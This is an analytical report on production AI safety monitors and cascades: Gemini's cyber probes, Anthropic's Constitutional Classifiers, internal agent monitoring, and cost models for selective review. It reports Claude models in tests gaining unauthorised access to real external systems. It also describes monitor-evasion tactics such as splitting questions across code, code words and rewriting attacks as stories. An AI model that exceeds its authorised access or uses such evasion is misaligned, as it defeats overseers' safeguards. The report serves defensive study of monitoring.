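Only a developer can measure how a monitor performs on its own users' traffic, and developers publish little about it. The fullest accounts of probes and cascades in live products are two from January 2026, one from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Both give more detail about tests on stored or specially written prompts than about live use.

### Google's probes for Gemini

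*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a monitor meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It checks users' messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the model's replies. The task is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw counts as harmless, while "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" counts as an attack.

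The Google DeepMind team trained its probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar input. Simple probes did worst on long prompts made up mostly of code, with the request for an attack at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Similar harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, because averaging hides short harmful passages in prompts this long. The probe that the team selected for further tests missed 3%. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless code elsewhere in the prompt doesn't lower the score.

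Keeping the highest score causes more false alarms on long prompts, because they have more chances to produce a high score by accident. The moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 experiments missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also fixed the dilution, cutting the share of long attacks that an attention probe missed from 88% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

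| Test set | Mean linear probe | Moving-average linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
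| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over a conversation, missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The last row combines the other rates using the team's chosen weights. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the miss rate 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless security questions or conversations 2. Flagging an extra 0.1% of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as missing an extra 1% of attacks. The weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so one false alarm is not necessarily worse than one miss. With the earlier losses of 100 for a miss and 5 for a false alarm, the ten-to-one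 ratio between the first two weights fits traffic in which about one request in 200 is an attack. The choice of weights also affects which monitor looks best. The moving-average probe missed the fewest attacks in three of the five attack sets but had the worst weighted error, mainly because of its false alarms on long prompts.

Choosing a better architecture reduced error much more than choosing the best of many training runs. The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while the typical run of the best architecture had an error 3.9 points lower than the typical run of the mean linear probe. The selected probe was not clearly better than the other leading designs, including one found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites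 a program to raise its score.

#### Adding a language model

The team then built a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The table shows that Flash is better at detecting attacks disguised as stories or spread over a conversation, while the probe is better on known jailbreaks and raises fewer false alarms on security questions. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again, as the theory of deferral predicts when the more expensive model is worse on some inputs. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every cost level.

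The evidence for this improvement is weak. The error bars overlap in most settings, and the team used test data to choose the best point on the cost curve, which slightly favours the cascade.

The saving is easier to believe, though its size is uncertain. The paper puts the cascade's cost at roughly a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much, so the paper's lower figure presumably comes from a different setting or from escalated prompts that were cheaper than average. Either way, the saving is large, and the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

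Attackers who adapt to the monitor remain a problem. In the story test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack once as a narrative, which got 42% of the attacks past the selected probe. A cascade can catch such an attack only if the probe's score falls between the two thresholds, and even Flash missed 21% of them. The team acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

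All these figures come from stored prompts, some of them real user traffic with personal information removed. The paper's only statement about live use is that its findings informed the successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini available to users. It does not give the share of live requests these probes flag or their miss rate. The offline results are good evidence that the selected probe handles long prompts better than simpler probes do, but they do not show how well Gemini's users are protected or whether the cascade is in use.

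### Anthropic's classifiers for Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about what is allowed. The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

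The 2025 experiments by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that probes could greatly reduce this overhead, but nobody had yet attacked the probes directly. The stored attacks had been written to get past other classifiers, which protected a different generation of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues warned that a cascade might be easier to attack than its strongest classifier, because a prompt never reaches the second stage if the weaker first stage classifies it as safe with high confidence.

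*Constitutional Classifiers++* next describes human red-teaming, in which people tried to break each system for a reward. Two tactics worked against the original design. Attackers split a harmful question across several functions in code and had Claude reassemble it, or they told Claude to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The reply then looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, then tried to reduce the compute it needed.

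| System | Computation, relative to the original design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

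A vulnerability counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

The final system works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads activations from Claude's layers while Claude processes the prompt and writes its reply, and keeps a moving average of its scores.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
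3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and stops the exchange if the result is too high.

The scores are logits, which are positive when a monitor's estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below. A strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score. For example, if the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the combined score is $0.55\times1-0.45\times3=-0.8$, so with a threshold of 0 the exchange would continue.

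#### What the probe saved

The cost formula for a two-stage cascade, $c_1+Dc_2$, explains most of the saving from the probe. In the cascade of two language models, the first cost about a third as much as the second and sent about 10% of traffic to it. If a call to the second model costs 1, the average cost per exchange was $0.33+0.10=0.43$, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. The probe costs almost nothing and sent on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the figure Anthropic reports.

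The earlier change from a single classifier to a cascade of language models cut computation by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage classifier and its more efficient pipeline would alone have cut it by a factor of 3, and adding a first stage contributed the remaining factor of 1.8.

#### Refusals and attacks

Anthropic measured the probe's 5.5% escalation rate and the whole system's 0.05% refusal rate on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on December 1, 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on its verdicts.

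In its public summary, Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first published system's 0.38%. The drop is 32% when measured against the newer version of that design in the table. The cascade of two language models refused less often than the final system, so part of the probe's saving in computation came with more refusals. The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so it is an upper limit on how often the system would have wrongly refused a query.

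The red-teaming results were good but do not prove that the final system is safer than its predecessors. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. But if the final system were as vulnerable per query as the cascade of two language models, attackers would still have had a 48% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Even at the original design's rate, the chance would have been 12%. These figures are calculated as if queries were independent, but attackers learn as they go. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

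The results of attacks on the cascade of two language models also depended on who the attackers were. Nobody in its reward programme found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Escalating on suspicion, uncertainty or topic

A monitor that follows the theory escalates cases with scores in a middle band and decides those above and below it without escalation. The cascade in the Gemini study does this. Claude's cascade escalates based on suspected harm rather than uncertainty. It sends every exchange that scores above a threshold to the second classifier, even one that the probe scores as certainly harmful.

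Of every million exchanges, the probe escalates 55,000, and only about 500 of those end in refusal. Letting the probe refuse the most obviously harmful ones on its own would therefore save less than 1% of calls to the second classifier, and users would lose the protection of a second opinion before a refusal.

The Gemini and Claude cascades need scores that rank requests well, but they do not need calibrated probabilities. Google's team chose thresholds that minimized the weighted error on labelled data. In its tests of single classifiers, Anthropic set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. These accounts show that developers can build a useful cascade without calibration, but neither account includes a test of the calibrated judges that Google DeepMind calls for in its safety plan.

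*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a different trigger in OpenAI's systems from 2025. A fast classifier first decides whether the content is related to biology, and only related content goes to a second monitor that uses more compute. A homework question about enzymes would get the full check, however innocent it looked. To avoid that check, an attacker would have to hide the topic, for example with code words, because sounding harmless would not be enough. The compute required depends on how common the topic is. If 3% of traffic concerns biology, the second monitor checks 3% of traffic. Screening for cyberattacks this way would take much more compute on a service that people use mainly for programming.

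Developers can also reduce the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. A user whose harmless request triggers such a safeguard still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. In the earlier example, an operator with no further check stops passing requests once the probability of harm reaches 4.8%. If rerouting lowers the loss from a false alarm from 5 to 1, that threshold falls to 1%, provided that the weaker model can't give dangerous help.

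### Active learning in production

Reports of active learning in live safety systems contain fewer figures. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a moderation system that used active learning to find rare kinds of harmful content for annotators to label.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) reports a very large reduction in the number of labels Google needed to train classifiers that detect unsafe ads. A language model first labels a large collection of ads from a written description of the problem, such as clickbait. The team then searches for pairs of similar ads with different labels, which suggests that the model is uncertain about where the boundary between the labels lies. Experts label these pairs, the team uses the new labels to train and test the model, and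 the cycle repeats.

After five or six rounds, 250 to 450 expert labels had replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The 10,000-fold figure in Google's title is the largest reduction the company reports from its production systems. In the experiments, a model with 3.25 billion parameters trained on the expert labels agreed with the experts 55–65% better than one trained on the crowd labels. King of Computer Media's *Google releases optimization method that can reduce the amount of data needed* (2025) adds that a smaller model only roughly matched its baseline.

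The reduction in labels cannot all be attributed to active selection, because Google changed the labellers and the selection rule at the same time. It also judged both models by their agreement with experts, which favours the model trained on expert labels. If crowd workers had a looser idea of clickbait, more of their labels would not have brought the other model into line with the experts. A fairer test would add a model trained on 450 randomly chosen ads with expert labels. About 95% of the ads were harmless, so that sample would contain only about 22 unsafe ones. Active selection would probably still do better, but by an unknown margin.

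The rule also shares the weakness of uncertainty sampling that Silcock and Löwe found with hate speech. If the model confidently labels a new kind of unsafe ad and everything similar to it as harmless, the experts will have no pair with different labels to check.

### Monitoring a company's own agents

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to mid-July, describes how the company monitors the AI agents its own staff use. Much of this monitoring is offline, meaning that it reviews agents' actions afterwards. According to the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is (2026), roughly half of the text these agents process passes through a monitor at some point. A second stage then filters out false positives, leaving about 50 records a week for researchers to read.

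Coverage is a more basic problem than any threshold, because a cascade cannot escalate what its first stage never reads. According to ai.rud.is, there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

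Anthropic also added a classifier to some of its reinforcement learning environments, modified so that training would not give the model an incentive to evade it. Without this change, a monitor used in training can teach a model to avoid detection instead of bad behaviour, and the monitor's scores would then become less reliable as training went on.

#### A search through 481 million records

One investigation shows how a cascade can work on stored records. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the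 scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff came across these records in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and sent 9.2 million records, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. It selected records for signs of internet access, which the harm requires, rather than by suspicion or uncertainty. A record that looked harmless was therefore still reviewed if it contained these signs, but the stage would miss internet access that left none of them.

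The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. By the same calculation as for planted requests, a search that misses half of such incidents has about a 6% chance of finding all four. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

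### Missing comparisons and missed harms

None of these reports has a control group. Anthropic can count how often its final system would have refused a request during one month, but it did not randomly assign some traffic to another cascade. When refusals or attacks fall after a new release, the cause could be the monitor, the new model or a change in what users ask. Red-teaming partly makes up for this because the experimenters know that every query is part of an attack, but paid attackers may try different things from real ones.

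The refusal and escalation rates also do not measure how many harmful exchanges the systems missed. The probe in Claude's cascade passed about 94.5% of the exchanges in the trial, but Anthropic does not report how many of those were harmful.

Running the second classifier on a random sample of the exchanges that the probe passed would reveal some of the harmful ones it missed. In Claude's cascade, a 1% sample would have increased calls to that classifier by about 17%. Publishing how many of the audited exchanges the classifier flags as harmful, alongside the refusal rate, would give outsiders a first estimate of how many harmful exchanges the cascade misses because the second classifier doesn't check all of them.

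Developers have reasons to withhold some details. An exact description of a monitor's gaps would help attackers, and future models could learn about the gaps from public documents in their training data. Cunningham and colleagues left out the true computing costs for commercial reasons. But leaving out details can also make a system look better than it is, and outsiders can seldom tell when it does.

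For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. As a best guess, they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the strength of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

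Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal report, without examining the monitors. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. If the reviewers are right that the models' limited capabilities explain most of the low risk, the case for relying on Anthropic's monitoring will weaken as its models improve, unless the monitoring improves too.

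## Costs and benefits of selective review

Once a cascade exists, an operator can use the per-case rule to decide which requests to escalate. Whether to build the cascade at all depends on totals across all traffic, including the cost of labels and upkeep and the amount of harm that gets through.

### A cost model for a day's traffic

Take a filter followed by a monitor, with human reviewers checking everything the monitor flags. Of $N$ interactions a day, a share $\pi$ is harmful. The filter passes on a share $r_1$ of the harmful interactions and $f_1$ of the harmless ones, and the monitor flags shares $r_2$ and $f_2$ of what it receives. The expected daily cost is

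$$\begin{aligned}&Nc_1+N\bigl[\pi r_1+(1-\pi)f_1\bigr]c_2+N\bigl[\pi r_1r_2+(1-\pi)f_1f_2\bigr]h\\&\quad+N\pi(1-r_1r_2)M+K.\end{aligned}$$

The first two terms are the cost of computation, at $c_1$ per interaction for the filter and $c_2$ for the monitor. The third is the cost of human review, at $h$ per flag, including false alarms. The fourth is the cost of missed harms, at $M$ each, and $K$ is the daily cost of labels and upkeep. If harmless users must wait while a reviewer decides, each false alarm has a further cost.

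An invented example shows which terms matter. Of 1,000,000 interactions a day, 100 are harmful. The filter costs almost nothing and passes on 5% of harmless interactions and 90% of harmful ones. The monitor costs $0.002 a case and flags 90% of harmful cases and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each human review costs $5, and reviewers make no mistakes. In the last column, the monitor's false-flag rate is 1% on the cases the filter passes on, because these are harder to judge.

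| | Monitor alone | Cascade | Cascade, 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions the monitor reads | 1,000,000 | 50,085 | 50,085 |
| Computation | $2,000 | $100 | $100 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Harms caught | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Human review | $5,450 | $655 | $2,905 |
| Total, before missed harms and upkeep | $7,450 | $755 | $3,005 |

The cascade saves about $6,700 a day and misses nine more harms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed harm costs less than about $740. With the higher false-flag rate, the break-even falls to about $490. In the earlier per-case example, a miss cost 100 times as much as a check, or $500 at $5 a check. At that cost, the cascade is worth building with the lower false-flag rate but falls just short with the higher one.

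More than 70% of the saving in the first case comes from reduced human review. The filter removes 95% of the monitor's false alarms only if its errors are independent of the monitor's. If every harmless interaction that the monitor flags also gets through the filter, reviewers still see all 1,000 false alarms, and the break-even drops to about $220.

The figure of 81 also assumes that the filter and the monitor miss harms independently. If their misses overlap, the cascade catches more. If the ten harms the filter dismisses are the same ten the monitor would have missed, the cascade catches 90, as many as the monitor alone, and costs less regardless of the cost assigned to a missed harm.

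### Rare harms

If one in 10,000 interactions is harmful, even a monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate raises eleven false alarms for every harm it catches. About 8% of its flags are correct, compared with 62% for the cascade in the first case and 14% in the second.

The break-even also depends heavily on how common harm is. With ten harmful interactions a day instead of 100, the saving hardly changes but the cascade's extra misses fall to only 0.9 a day, so the break-even rises to about $7,400. With 1,000 a day it falls to about $80. Rare harm therefore favours the cascade if it is no more serious than common harm, but it often is more serious. Doubling the assumed number of harms and halving the assumed cost of each leaves the decision almost unchanged.

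### Upkeep and labels

If refitting and testing the filter costs $30,000 per release and the deployed model has four releases a year, upkeep comes to about $330 a day. If a missed harm costs $500, the cascade in the first case gains about $2,200 a day per million interactions before upkeep, so it pays for itself above roughly 150,000 interactions a day. Below that volume, a service would do better to run the monitor on everything.

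Checking the filter's recall can cost more than maintaining it. By the earlier audit formula, an operator who wants to show that the filter dismisses at most 20 harms a day needs about 142,500 human audits, none of which finds a harm. At $5 each, the audits cost $712,500, which is more than the cascade saves in three months. Testing the filter with planted harmful requests costs far less but cannot replace the audits.

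Active selection saves money when the number of labels it saves, times the price of a label, exceeds the added cost of scoring the pool, retraining and engineering. If it cuts the labels needed from 10,000 to 5,000, as large a proportional saving as Duan and colleagues measured, it saves $25,000 with expert labels at $5 each. Scoring a million logged requests with a committee of five models, at $0.002 per model, costs $10,000 a round, so five rounds cost $50,000 and lose money. Scoring a random 100,000 of them costs $5,000 over five rounds, and using heads on a shared model costs even less. With labels from a language model at one cent each, the saving is only $50, which is less than the cost of an afternoon of engineering time for any selection method.

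Random labelling is hardly practical when harm is rare. At one harm in 10,000 interactions, finding each harmful example by random search costs about $50,000. Better labels can also recover their cost by improving the monitor. If $25,000 of well-chosen labels raised the filter's recall from 90% to 95%, the cascade would catch 4.5 more harms a day. If catching each harm is worth $500, the labels would pay for themselves in about 11 days.

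### Studies that put a price on human review

If the reviewer is perfect, escalating is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Two recent studies use very different values for this ratio.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a cascade of a small model, a large model and a human expert. They set a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.1 for a referral to the expert, so a referral lowers the expected penalty when the chance of error is above 10%. They also set a penalty of 0.00001 per unit of computation. To count the units, they added the tokens a model reads to five times the tokens it writes, then multiplied the sum by the model's size in billions of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 100 tokens and writes 200 would incur a penalty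 of 0.088, almost as much as a referral. By contrast, in the invented example above, a human review costs 2,500 times as much as a call to the monitor.

The main test used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The best signal for deferring was P(True), with the large model judging the small model's answer, which takes less computation than writing its own. On easy school science questions, the cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computation than switching to the large model outright. On harder science questions the gain was 38%, and on two sets of medical questions there was no measurable gain. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade had no clear advantage on any of the four datasets.

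Fanconi and van der Schaar also adjusted the thresholds as the system received correct answers to the questions it referred. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total loss than either model with its own referral rule on three of the four datasets. The result is hard to interpret, because the formula they print for adjusting the thresholds counts each referral as a full error plus 0.1, so referring a question always adds more loss than answering it wrongly. The system also gets feedback only on referred questions, so confident mistakes don't change the thresholds.

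Content moderation is closer to safety monitoring. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small "meta-model" to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict was right. Its inputs were the verdict's token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and two flags the language model could raise, one for missing evidence and one for cases the policy did not cover. The flags help with routing, since a senior reviewer can take cases with missing evidence, while cases outside the policy call for a clearer policy or new training labels.

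One analysis estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when customers left. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. At that ratio, escalating a verdict is worth its cost only when the verdict has at least a 64% chance of being wrong.

For GPT-4o-mini on a public collection of moderated texts, the paper reports a cost of $38 with the meta-model and $132 with the best simple uncertainty score, compared with $127 for never escalating. But its formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It includes only the cost of errors that get through, then also subtracts the cost of errors that reviewers catch. The last column removes the double counting, using the numbers of caught errors implied by the paper's F1 scores.

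| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors caught, of 135 | Published cost | Cost of reviews and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simple uncertainty score | 331 | about 113 | $132 | about $220 |
| Meta-model | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $122 |

The meta-model still costs clearly less than the simple score, but only slightly less than never escalating. For the other models tested, the same correction makes escalating cost about as much as never escalating, or more. The main reason is that errors in this study had a low cost. If a missed error cost as much as ten reviews, never escalating would cost as much as 1,350 reviews, the simple score about 550 and the meta-model about 500. The meta-model would then lose most of its advantage over the simple score, because catching more errors would matter more than avoiding reviews.

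Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-model needs labelled data and that real penalties vary with severity and reviewer expertise. Both studies used the dataset's labels in place of a human reviewer, so neither measured how people handle the cases they receive.

### What breast screening adds

Large studies have tested selective review in breast screening with real radiologists. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. AI can reduce this work by identifying exams that need less attention.

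Most of these systems use a risk score, which ranks exams by how likely they are to show cancer, not by how likely the AI is to be wrong. An obvious tumour has a high risk score and low uncertainty. The commercial system Transpara, for example, gives each exam a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. A score of 10 places an exam in the most suspicious tenth, but it is not a probability of cancer or of error.

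The best evidence for triage by risk is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the AI group, two radiologists read the exams with the highest risk scores. One radiologist read each of the others and also saw the regions the AI had marked as suspicious. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, this cut reading work by 44.2% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. In the final results, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, sensitivity (recall) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

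The MASAI trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds because screening missed them or they weren't yet visible. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Safety teams have no equivalent measure, because operators seldom find out later that they missed a harmful conversation. The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing radiologists the regions the AI marked, and at least one radiologist still read every exam.

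#### Triage by uncertainty

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a design closer to a monitoring cascade. The AI decided exams it scored below a low threshold or above a high one and referred the rest to a radiologist. On exams from two sites that had supplied no training data, the AI alone was less accurate than a single radiologist. The combination was 2.6 percentage points more sensitive and 1.0 point more specific than the radiologist, and the AI correctly classified 63% of exams as normal. A model that is less accurate than a human reviewer on average can therefore still improve the system if it decides only the cases where it is reliable. The data excluded cancers that the original screening had missed, and the company that makes the system funded the study.

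*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) evaluated a later version of this system in 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 57% of exams as normal and warned radiologists who were about to dismiss a highly suspicious one. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled a slightly smaller share of women for further tests when using AI. They chose for each exam whether to use the AI, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. They still read the exams tagged normal, spending a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on unclassified exams.

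The "normal" tag may have made radiologists read less carefully. Among exams tagged normal, they found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 when neither reader had used the AI, and 1.3 when at least one had. These rates are based on 45 cancers in non-randomised groups, so chance or selection could explain the difference. Even so, a safety team that shows reviewers a monitor's score should test whether the score changes how carefully they read.

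*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a statement from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study in which Verboom and colleagues gave each stored exam a probability of cancer and a separate uncertainty score. The AI decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. This reduced the reading work by 38%, with 6.6 cancers detected per 1,000, compared with 6.7 under standard reading. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. In two cases where its risk score would have missed a cancer, high uncertainty would have sent the exam to radiologists, but in a third the AI was certain of its wrong answer.

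No randomised trial has compared the two kinds of score directly, so MASAI's success supports selective review in general and uncertainty estimates only indirectly. A Spanish trial took triage further than MASAI did, with no radiologist reading the two-thirds of exams with the lowest risk (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Detection rose by 15%, but so did the share of women called back. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

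#### What the screening savings are worth

Selective review can reduce reading without saving money on it. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) modelled a hospital where AI removes the second reading for 70% of exams. Each reading costs €2.70, so this saves €1.89 per exam on average, but the AI licence costs €1.90. Over a lifetime of screening for 1,000 women, the model showed no net saving on reading. The overall saving of about €59,000 came from lower treatment costs, mainly because the model assumed that AI finds cancers earlier.

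*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) uses a model in which a British radiologist's reading costs £25.11 and the AI costs £5.91. Computer systems, governance and staff oversight make up £3.89 of the AI's cost, nearly twice the £2.02 licence.

| Who reads the exam | Cost per woman, compared with two radiologists | Cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
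|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | – | 1,545 |
| One radiologist and AI | £31 less | 1,506 |
| Two radiologists and AI | £73 more | 1,491 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 1,535 |

At the £20,000 that British authorities will pay for a year of healthy life, AI alone is the best option. AI alone saves about £440,000 for each additional cancer death, compared with using one radiologist and AI. A programme that puts a higher value on preventing a death, or doubts that the AI would perform as well without a human reader, would choose differently. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* favours AI with a radiologist, because AI alone finds more cancers but costs more. The choice between an automated reader and a mixed system therefore depends on local prices and error rates, and the same is true for monitors.

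### Whether the saving justifies the misses

Comparing 90 harms caught with 81 assumes that the operator can afford either system. With a budget of $2,000 a day, the monitor alone could cover only 27% of traffic and would catch about 24 harms. The cascade could cover all of it and catch 81, or 54 with the higher false-flag rate. If much of a company's traffic is unmonitored, wider coverage is probably the best use of the savings.

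An operator can also spend the savings on a stronger second stage, but the filter's recall limits the benefit. Even a perfect monitor behind the original filter would catch only 90 harms. Suppose the operator loosens the filter to pass on 20% of harmless interactions and 98% of harmful ones, and adds a monitor that costs ten times as much, catches 97% of harmful interactions and still falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones. This cascade would catch 95 harms for about $5,500 a day, so it would catch more than the original monitor and cost less. Running the stronger monitor on everything would catch 97 harms for about $25,500 a day, so each additional harm caught would cost more than $10,000.

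Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Shah and colleagues list latency, privacy, availability and complexity alongside computation. A request that goes through every stage takes longest, and if a person must decide before the chatbot replies, the user may wait for hours. Reviewing after the reply avoids this delay but cannot prevent the first harm. The cascade improves privacy because reviewers read about 130 conversations a day instead of 1,090. Labelling and random audits partly offset this benefit because people then read ordinary conversations that no monitor flagged. Each stage also adds complexity and needs its own tests. A fault in the filter produces fewer alarms, which people can mistake for a drop in harmful conversations.

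Reviewer fatigue could favour either design. When eleven of twelve flags are false, reviewers may start to dismiss real harms. If they missed one in ten, the monitor alone would stop only 81 harms, the same as the cascade with perfect reviewers. But a cascade sends reviewers a higher share of difficult cases, which take longer and tire them faster, so the $5 price of a review would be too low.

The most serious objection is that a rare miss could be catastrophic. Suppose one missed harm in 100,000 leads to a loss of $1 billion. The average cost of a miss is then at least $10,000, far above every break-even in the main example. Yet nine extra misses a day would cause such a loss only about once in 30 years, so an operator who estimated $M$ from five years of incidents would most likely have seen no such loss. In this case, the operator cannot determine from past losses whether the saving is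 worthwhile.

An operator can exempt the most dangerous subjects from the filter and still keep most of the saving, much as OpenAI's topic trigger does for biology. If these subjects make up 3% of traffic, sending all of that traffic to the monitor adds at most $60 a day for computation and $150 a day for reviewing false alarms, with the review cost rising to $1,500 if the false-flag rate is 1%. Disguised requests can still be missed, and the operator has to know in advance which subjects could lead to a catastrophe.

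Falling prices strengthen the case for a single good monitor, but the effect can be small. If the monitor's price drops to a tenth, the break-even in the first case falls only from about $740 to $550, because most of the saving was in human review. If the filter removes none of the false alarms, the break-even falls to about $26, and the operator then has little reason to let the filter dismiss anything. They can instead run both models on every interaction and combine the scores, which keeps the filter's evidence about false alarms but prevents it from cancelling a high-confidence alarm from the monitor.
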